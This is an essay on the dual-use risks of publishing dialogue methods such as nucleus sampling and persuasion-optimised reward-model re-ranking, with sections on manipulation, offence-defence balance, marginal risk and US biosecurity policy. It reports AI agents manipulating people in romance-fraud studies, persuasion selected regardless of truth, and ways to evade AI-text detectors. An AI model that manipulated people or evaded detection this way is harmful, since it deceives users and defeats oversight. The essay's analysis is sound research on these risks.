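# Publishing methods that make AI dialogue more coherent or persuasive: dual-use risks and developers' responsibility

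## Dialogue methods, dual use and who counts as a developer

Conversational AI systems talk with people in text or speech. Most are built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Researchers in universities, companies and government institutes publish methods that make these systems more coherent, so that replies stay on topic and do not repeat themselves, or more persuasive, so that more people change their minds or act. Health services and charities can use these methods, but so can fraudsters and propagandists. Work done for a legitimate purpose that can also serve a harmful one is usually called dual-use. Researchers disagree about whether publishing these methods does harm, and about what the people who devised a method are still responsible for once others use it.

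Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI model with 18 fundraising canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with the model or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the model to follow one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves ("impact-efficacy" information). Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised average giving by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither effect showed in a new decision about donating.

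A fraudster with a fake disaster appeal could give a model the same instruction, change the name of the charity and invent the facts. It would hardly matter that the effect fades, because the fraudster needs only one payment. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves list scams among the likely misuses of persuasive AI. The instruction came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight such instructions on a chatbot that asked people to sign real petitions. Each instruction raised the share who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points.

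Those experiments did not test fake appeals, so extending their results from charity to fraud is an inference. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for it. The paper examines romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks before proposing a fake investment. In a small study, 22 volunteers spent seven days exchanging messages with two partners they believed were human, one of them an AI agent. They complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human operators' requests. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, since friendly, supportive messages look harmless, which suggests that misuse may be hard to detect from the text alone.

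### Methods, datasets, weights and products

The instruction in the fundraising experiment is a method, meaning a technique that its inventors describe fully enough for others to repeat. A method can be an equation, a program, a training recipe or, as here, a few lines of English. After publishing a method, its inventors cannot recall it or control how it is used, and they seldom learn who has used it.

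Datasets, model weights and products, which people also loosely call "the AI", differ in how much control their owners keep after release. A dataset is the collection of text or recorded conversations from which a model learns. Its owner can keep it private or attach a licence, but a licence restrains only those who respect it, and copies stay in circulation after the owner takes the file down. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (an API), which lets them refuse requests and close accounts. Others publish the weights, so attackers can run a capable model entirely offline, beyond any oversight, and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both problems in its discussions of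 cyberattacks and biological weapons. A product is the service that people use, made up of a model and its instructions, filters, interface and terms of use. Its operator can change it or shut it down.

In the fundraising experiment, no single party controlled all these layers. Anthropic held the weights of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers ran the chat platform, a temporary product. A public paper described the strategy. Anthropic could close the account of a fraudster who used the strategy on Claude, but it could not stop them from using it with an open-weight model.

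In this scheme, a method developer is a person or group that devises and publishes a method, whether or not they also train a model or run a service. Many are academics who never deploy anything. Companies often fill several roles at once, which makes it easy to blame a method's inventor for a product operator's decision, or the reverse.

### Nucleus sampling, a method for coherence

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and a separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one. The choice of decoding method strongly affects the text, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Searching for the most probable continuation overall produced text that got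 stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while drawing words at random according to their probabilities produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle.

Holtzman and colleagues traced the nonsense to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of unsuitable words to which a model gives a tiny probability each. Each is rarely drawn, but together they come up noticeably often, and after one odd word the model has an odd text to continue. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail. It ranks the words by probability and adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches a preset threshold, *p*. It then discards the remaining words, divides each surviving probability by the total so that they again sum to one, and draws the next word from those left.

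Suppose four words are possible and the threshold is 0.9. The first two words have a combined probability of only 0.80, so the procedure adds the third, which brings the total to 0.95, and drops the fourth. Dividing the probability of each remaining word by 0.95 gives the new probabilities, which sum to one apart from rounding.

| Word | Model's probability | Running total | Probability after the cut |
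|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling improves on the older top-*k* sampling, which always keeps a fixed number of words, by letting the number vary from step to step. If the model gives one word a 97% probability, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only that word. If hundreds of nouns would fit equally well, it keeps hundreds. A fixed number would be too large in the first case or too small in the second. In tests on GPT-2, nucleus sampling came closest of the methods tested to matching the predictability of human text, and it scored best on a measure that combined human ratings with variety. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues called such truncation methods ubiquitous. They also explained part of why these methods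 work: discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every word drawn could really occur in that place.

The decoding procedure does not depend on the text's subject, audience or purpose. It works the same way for a hospital leaflet as for a fake dating profile, and its inventors could not have adjusted it to favour the leaflet. However, the choice of decoding method does affect how easily software detects machine-written text.

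### Reward-model re-ranking, a method for persuasion

Re-ranking is designed for a specific purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, developed their version at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with several universities. They began with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had argued for a political position. Each participant had stated an opinion on a 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation. The team used these records to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which scores replies. It was trained to predict how far a conversation would shift the listener's opinion, given everything both sides had said so far.

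At each turn, the dialogue model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment). The reward model then scored each one by the shift in points it predicted, given the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

The researchers class this as post-training, meaning training done after a model has learned general language, to shape how it behaves, although the weights of the model that writes the replies never change. The technique requires only a supply of alternative replies, which anyone with API access can get from a closed model. The team could not retrain many of the commercial models they studied, because the companies kept the weights, but they could re-rank the output of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Keeping weights private therefore does less to contain this method than one might expect. The method is limited mainly by how much the replies differ, because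 a scorer can do little with a dozen versions of the same reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why re-ranking helped commercial models less than open ones. Among the open models, it made a small Llama model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

The score measures only predicted change of opinion, so a true statement and a false one get the same score if they are predicted to move the listener equally. In the fundraising paper, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mainly on how those who build and deploy it train, prompt and oversee it. Developers who only publish a method do none of this for later users, but anyone who copies the method also copies their choice of what to reward.

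Developers use several other techniques for the same purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust a model's weights so that it imitates chosen examples; the same team used about 9,000 of its most persuasive conversations. Prompting gives the model written instructions, such as the impact-efficacy strategy, without changing its weights. In reinforcement learning with simulated listeners, a model practises persuading a second model that plays the audience, and training reinforces whatever changes the second model's simulated opinion. How well this training works on people depends on how realistic the simulation is. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out the same weakness in tests that use simulated users.

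### Three definitions of dual use

The oldest sense of "dual use" comes from export control. European Union law counts as dual-use any goods, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) object in *Thorny Roses* that this definition fits only some projects in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. For example, a developer who checked only for military applications would miss the risk of a dialogue method being used for romance scams.

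Hovy and Spruit (2016) brought a much wider sense of dual use into NLP in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they defined dual-use problems as "unintended consequences" of research that "negatively affect people's lives", so a problem can count even if nobody acts maliciously. They asked little of researchers, who may not be directly responsible for such consequences but can acknowledge them, raise awareness and lead the discussion. Van Miltenburg (2025) used the same definition in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, a survey of specialists in computer-written text, whose answers ranged from phishing to the loss of creative jobs and data centres' water use.

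Kaffee and colleagues, who drew on their own survey, wanted a narrower definition that a researcher could turn into a checklist. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended harm, such as gender bias in a translation system, and tools whose main use they regard as harmful from the start, such as software that predicts which offenders will reoffend. Their account of harm also covers "violence" but not "sanction", which is roughly violence that those in power regard as justified. That makes the definition hard to apply to propaganda, since a government that manipulates its own citizens will usually consider itself justified.

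A team might publish a re-ranking method for a chatbot that helps people stop smoking. The civilian and military definition requires the team to ask only whether an armed force could use the method, perhaps for psychological operations. The definition from *Thorny Roses* also requires it to consider a tobacco seller who retrains the scorer to keep smokers buying, or a fraudster who uses the method to sell a useless cure. The natural precautions concern who gets the code and whether to release the trained scorer.

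Hovy and Spruit's definition also covers harm caused by a clinic that uses the method in good faith. The clinic's chatbot may exaggerate the benefits of a treatment because exaggeration scored well. Or the clinic may cut the hours of its human counsellors, so that patients can no longer reach one. Neither is malicious reuse, but the first traces back to the published method, and the team could have reduced the risk by training the scorer to penalise false claims. Under the narrow definition, the team would have focused on malicious reuse instead.

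Kaffee and colleagues cite the ethicist David Resnik's warning that an overly broad definition of dual use makes the risks unmanageable. A definition that covers both fraud and data centres' water use comes close to being too broad. A workable compromise is to use "dual use" for the capacity of legitimate work to serve harm, military or not, and "downstream effects" for everything, good or bad, that results from what other people do with a method. The clinic's exaggerating chatbot is then a downstream effect that the developer ought to consider, even though the clinic is not an attacker.

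### Persuasion and manipulation

Fraud is easy to condemn because the fraudster lies. Many uses of a persuasion method involve no outright lie, so judging them requires distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

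El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, draw a similar line in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), but they use "persuasion" for both kinds and call the acceptable kind "rational persuasion". Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's capacity to decide for themselves. They also distinguish process harm, which lies in the manipulation itself even if the victim ends up no worse off, from outcome harm, which lies in what follows. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For example, someone persuaded by good reasons to eat more healthily may still develop an eating disorder.

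The distinction matters legally. Akbulut and colleagues, who adopt these definitions, note that the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes and prohibits the practices it lists only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that shamed a customer into buying a worthwhile gym membership would be manipulative under DeepMind's definition but would probably fall outside that prohibition.

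El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites well-established health benefits and, in the same conversation, shames the client about their body. The two are also hard to separate in experiments. An experiment can show that opinions moved by ten points without showing how much of the movement came from good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" even in a study of manipulation.

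Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each account faces counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, because the victim will almost certainly notice them. If it has to bypass conscious deliberation, then taking a reliable witness's word looks like being manipulated, as Klenk (2024) observes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. A speaker can also mislead with accurate information by choosing what to mention, as when a charity chatbot reports only its most successful projects.

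The trickery account, which looks for an intention to mislead, fits the fraudster well but automated systems badly. Klenk describes a website owner who lets software test several page designs and install whichever sells most. The winning design may trap customers in a subscription, though the owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk proposes looking for indifference instead. On his account, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and its means were not chosen to show people good reasons.

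Klenk described systems tuned for effective influence as a future possibility, and a year later the re-ranking experiments had produced one. It seems to meet his criterion for manipulation almost by construction, since the scorer selects replies only for their predicted effect. If the selected reply is an accurate, relevant statistic, it is rational persuasion under El-Sayed's definition, which applies to the text, but manipulative under Klenk's criterion, which applies to how the reply was selected.

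One can object that this condemns too much, including a charity that tests two honest letters and sends the one that raises more money. The objection has some force, but the charity has presumably thrown out dishonest drafts first, and the re-ranker has no such step. Adding one, for instance by scoring candidates for accuracy and relevance before effect, would narrow the gap between the verdicts on the two cases. Those who write up the method are best placed to add this step, because once the method is published, every user can decide whether to keep it.

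## The theoretical case for publishing and for withholding

An accurate description of a method can lead to harm because it makes the method worth copying. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some hazards lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The trained reward model behind a persuasive chatbot would be a milder case. Others lie in an idea alone, because a capable group that knows something can be done will often work out the details. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which a publication adds no dangerous facts but directs an adversary to the most potent of those already known. For example, an experiment that compares eight well-known persuasion techniques, such as telling donors what their money achieves, means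 a fraudster doesn't have to test them.

Secrecy also has hazards. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because an adversary infers that whatever others are hiding must be valuable. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. His catalogue of hazards is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish a given method. That decision requires comparing how much publication would help people who would misuse the method with how much it would help people who would stop them.

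### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors in that comparison. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the term to knowledge, which favours offence if it helps attackers more than defenders. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so a paper that favours offence may still be worth publishing.

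Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They may discover the method themselves or learn it from other attackers. A fraud business that records which messages bring in money could discover re-ranking on its own, and would already have data for training a scorer. A prompt is even easier to share. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attackers. Many others have less talent and computing power, and more people can reproduce a method from a paper than could have invented it.

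Attackers must also be able to understand the paper and apply it. What else they need depends on what the researchers release. The fundraising instruction can be used as written, whereas re-ranking requires a trained scorer and someone to connect it to a chatbot. Published code helps attackers who cannot program well, and published weights help those who cannot afford the training. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the method but not to invent it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For re-ranking, that probably means a mid-sized fraud operation with one competent engineer. A state propaganda agency may not need the paper, and a lone scammer may not be able to use it without a coding assistant that can build a program from a written description.

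Knowledge intended for defence can also help attackers. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), which aims to make online conversation safer by predicting persuasion, acknowledges a dual-use dilemma. A program that recognises persuasive text can also rank an attacker's drafts. Research that could help attackers can also be useful for defence, since a platform could use a published reward model to look for unusually persuasive accounts. Persuasion differs in this respect from nuclear engineering, where, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

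### Patching software and patching listeners

Researchers who find security flaws in software usually publish them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two long-standing practices. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw immediately to force defenders to act. In responsible disclosure, the finder tells the affected company privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair. AI researchers applied these ideas in 2019 when they debated OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, and Shevlane and Dafoe think they did so too readily.

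Disclosure suits software because defenders can usually act on it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a computer security researcher who, in 2003, published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings worldwide.

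Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody would want to abolish. Misuse of persuasive dialogue exploits people's readiness to be moved by what others tell them, and without that readiness they could not learn anything in conversation.

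The first factor for defenders is whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. Large platforms employ many AI researchers and may well discover a persuasion method before anyone publishes it, in which case they would learn little from the paper. A warning also adds little if the misuse is obvious. Listeners have no research staff to discover such methods, but reading the paper would hardly help them, since they never see the replies that a scorer rejected.

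Publication may also draw more people into working on defences, though this is uncertain. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 papers on attacking AI systems and 90 on defending them at security venues. The numbers were nearly even at general AI venues, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. These counts do not cover persuasion, and one good defence may work against many attacks, but they give little support to the assumption that each published attack leads to a defence.

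The next factor is whether an effective defence exists. The usual proposal is software that detects AI-written text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people can often remove or alter the watermarks used to identify such text, and that detectors that work without watermarks have had limited success. Attackers can also use a detector to select text that evades it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research. When the team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A re-ranker could do the same by marking down any reply that a detector flags. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote a message, and honest organisations such as charities use chatbots too.

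Finally, defenders have to spread any defence they find. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that language models out-persuaded people paid to be persuasive, both when arguing for the truth and when deceiving. It recommends public education in AI literacy and critical thinking. Such education has to reach people one by one, and Shevlane and Dafoe fear that such general warnings would lead people to distrust true information as well.

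Fraud is easier to defend against than propaganda, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment without changing the victim's mind, but there is no similar check between a political conversation and a vote. The security case for publishing is therefore weaker for a method that changes opinions than for one useful mainly for fraud.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. In an appendix, they extend the analysis to careless users, such as a clinic whose chatbot exaggerates a treatment's benefits. Here the method itself is at fault, so its developers can delay publication until they have fixed it.

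*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" may refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, and concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible. For instance, publishing a persuasion method might lead to more attempted scams while better payment checks reduce the money lost, so anyone who uses the framework has to specify which outcome matters.

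### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 harmful groups will obtain a method if its developers keep it private and 30 will if they publish it. Each group would do one unit of harm. Publication also lets defenders block a share *d* of the total harm, while without it they block nothing. Withholding then leads to 10 units of harm and publishing to 30 × (1 − *d*), so publishing leads to less harm only if *d* exceeds two thirds.

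Now suppose 25 groups would have found the method anyway. Publishing then adds only five, so *d* need only exceed one sixth. In general, if *A* groups get the method without publication and *B* groups get it with publication, *d* must exceed 1 − *A*/*B*. Two people who agree about how well defences work can therefore disagree about publishing if their estimates of *A* differ.

The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the 20 newcomers are less skilled and do half a unit of harm each, total harm after publication would be 20 units without any defense, and the threshold falls to one half. If instead defenders would have blocked a quarter of the harm without the paper, the threshold rises to three quarters.

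| Invented case | Harm if withheld | Harm if published | Publishing lowers harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups get the method anyway | 10 | 30 × (1 − *d*) | *d* > 2/3 |
| 25 groups get it anyway | 25 | 30 × (1 − *d*) | *d* > 1/6 |
| 10 get it anyway; newcomers do half as much harm | 10 | 20 × (1 − *d*) | *d* > 1/2 |
| 10 get it anyway; defenders would block a quarter regardless | 7.5 | 30 × (1 − *d*) | *d* > 3/4 |

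Nobody has measured *A*, *B* or *d* for a persuasion method. *A* is especially hard to measure because it describes a world in which the paper never appeared. The calculation also leaves out every benefit except defence, but if a method helps many people stop smoking, publishing it could be justified even if it leads to some additional fraud.

### Marginal risk

In the debate about releasing model weights, the same counterfactual concern is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming. The paper proposes a six-step assessment, which also fits methods if the baseline changes. For re-ranking, the natural baseline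 is a capable model with an ordinary prompt.

The first step in applying the assessment to romance fraud would be to specify who would use re-ranking, with what resources and against whom. The next two steps describe the existing risk, including what human scammers already achieve, and the existing defences, such as payment checks. The fourth is to look for evidence that re-ranked messages extract more money than messages from a model that is only prompted. The last two cover how easily defenders could adapt and which assumptions the analysis rests on. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for making fake sexual images of real people.

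Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers. It nevertheless became influential. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that risks from openness should be assessed in this way. The next year's report added that the assessment is complex in practice and that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. OpenAI had raised the same concern about its own gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which recommends considering absolute risk as well. In another invented case, ten methods that each raise total harm by 5% over the previous one would together raise it by about 63%.

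As a partial remedy, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed judging a strand of research together with the methods likely to grow out of it. For example, some people thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because others can modify the model afterwards. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare results with a baseline. The lack of such comparisons weakens confident claims on both sides and is not evidence that the marginal risk is low.

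### "Someone else will publish"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. In the worked example, they are claiming that *A* is 25 rather than 10. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument when attackers would discover the method themselves, but not when other researchers would publish it. They argue that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

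The exclusion can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 10 groups would find the method unaided and another 15 would get it only from a rival team's paper. For a team that considers only its own paper, publishing is better if defenders can block more than one sixth of the harm. For the field as a whole, they would have to block more than two thirds, because only 10 groups would have the method if every team withheld it. If defenders can block half the harm, each team can correctly calculate that publishing is better given what its rivals will do, even though everyone would be safer if all the teams withheld.

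One difficulty with Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is that a team that holds back cannot make its rivals do the same. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones. Persuasion methods are especially hard to contain because a small team can devise one. The field-wide threshold seems right for a conference or funder that can influence many teams. A lone team may reasonably use the lower threshold, but only if it has evidence that a rival is close, and it should still count the harm done before the rival publishes.

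### Concentrated power and outside scrutiny

A company that discovers how to make its chatbot more persuasive and withholds the method from the public can still use it on its customers. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, notes that closed publication systematically favours large institutions over small ones and that an organisation may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Bostrom similarly observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. This objection to withholding is stronger for persuasion than for most technologies, because influence over opinion is itself a form of power.

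However, publishing does not spread that power evenly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and conversation logs that closed developers collect. Re-ranking depends on such records, so although publication lets a charity compete, a company with many millions of conversations could get more out of the same paper.

The stronger argument for openness is that it allows scrutiny. Outsiders can't object that a scorer ignores accuracy unless its designers have described how it works. A regulator who has read about reward models for persuasion knows to ask a company whether it uses one. Openness may also help defenders build tools. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, argued that well-funded propagandists could build a model like GPT-2 themselves, and that the only practical defence was to give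 the wider community the same tools so that it could identify and answer disinformation.

The weakness of detectors undercuts the part of Howard's argument that relies on identification. People can still answer propaganda with better arguments, but this does little for the victim of a private conversation that nobody else sees. Scrutiny does not require full publication. Crootof suggests that researchers can be open about what a system does and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge their reasons. For example, developers could report the size of an effect and the absence of an accuracy check, but give the trained scorer only to vetted researchers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes such structured access for sensitive research by AI systems, on the ground that unconditional openness may no longer be safe in some fields, including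 biology.

### What a delay can achieve

Publication is irreversible, whereas researchers who withhold a method can still publish it later. Crootof observes that this asymmetry and the difficulty of predicting misuse favour caution, but that strict caution would also block a great deal of useful work. Almost any method might turn out to be harmful, so that possibility alone cannot decide whether to publish. Delaying publication is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime.

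Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that restrictions cannot contain a given level of AI capability for long, because it rapidly becomes cheaper once someone reaches it, but that they can give defenders time to prepare. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly expect restrictions on the spread of AI to gain a few months at most. They would put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. These arguments concern what models can do, but for a method that can be described in a paragraph, the buffer may end on the day anyone publishes it.

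A delay also matters because defences take time to build. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group with the method does one unit of harm a year. If the developers withhold it, 10 groups have it in the first year and 25 in the second, as others rediscover it, which makes 35 units of harm over the two years. If the developers publish at once, 30 groups have it in both years, which makes 60 units without defences. Defences that worked immediately would have to block more than five twelfths of that harm for publication to do less harm than withholding. If they started working only in the second year, they would have to block more than five sixths of that year's harm. Banks might be able to block about that much fraud if the developers warned them before publishing. For political persuasion, where the proposed defence is to teach the public to think more critically, a year's notice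 would probably change little.

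## The comparison with biosecurity

Life scientists have been making decisions about risky publications for longer than AI researchers have, and the United States has built a system to oversee those decisions. Its central term, dual use research of concern (DURC), covers legitimate research whose results someone could use directly to harm public health, agriculture or national security. Some writers want to treat text generators the same way. Whether that would help with persuasion methods depends partly on how well the system has worked in biology.

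### From the Fink report to the DURC policies

The system grew out of the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee. The committee listed seven "experiments of concern", including those that make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless. Under its proposal, researchers planning one would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions. The committee also proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but wanted scientists to keep governing their own publications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The government created the board but, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, did not officially respond to the board's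 2007 proposal for an oversight framework until late 2011.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altering the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked NSABB for advice. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments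 and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the security risk.

Under the board's plan, certain authorised researchers would have received the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. But the restrictions lasted only a few months and ended after the original article was revised, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) recount in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Both flu papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, some 40 flu researchers halted their experiments on the virus for about a year.

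NSABB became involved very late, after both teams had finished their work. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta three months before the board made its recommendation. Redaction could still have hidden the methods, but by then any capable laboratory knew that the experiment could succeed, and in Bostrom's terms that knowledge is itself a hazard.

Later rules therefore focused on experiments before they began. The White House issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the dispute, as Holtcamp (2012) reported in *One Study, Two Paths*. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own duties, and a 2017 framework guided funding for work on potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the government combined these rules and extended special review to more studies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's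 *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

### The 2026 US policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for that version to be replaced. The United States Government (2026) released the replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban covers a project if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes, which closely follow a list that NSABB adopted in 2007, include making an agent more harmful, making it resistant to vaccines or treatment, helping it spread more easily and changing its range of hosts. If one of these outcomes is only a possibility, an independent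 body must review the project before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy is much milder on publication. Journals "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" giving such manuscripts a stricter review than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify such work, authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information imposed as a condition of their funding. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy gives no government body a general veto over papers. Its definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", so what a project would teach others can count against it at the funding stage.

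The ban largely exempts AI research. Scientists may build computational models, and even use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A group of government agencies will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described this as alluding to the risks of AI without imposing a ban. The boundary makes sense in biology, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. A persuasion method never has to be made into a physical thing, so a rule that took effect only at that stage would never cover it.

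Earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This closes a gap, since unlisted microbes can also be dangerous, but it makes the rules harder to interpret. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the banned categories were broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks.

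A pause that began in 2025 gives some idea of how restrictions can hold up research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged work would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Guidance was due in November.

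### Carrying the idea over to text generators

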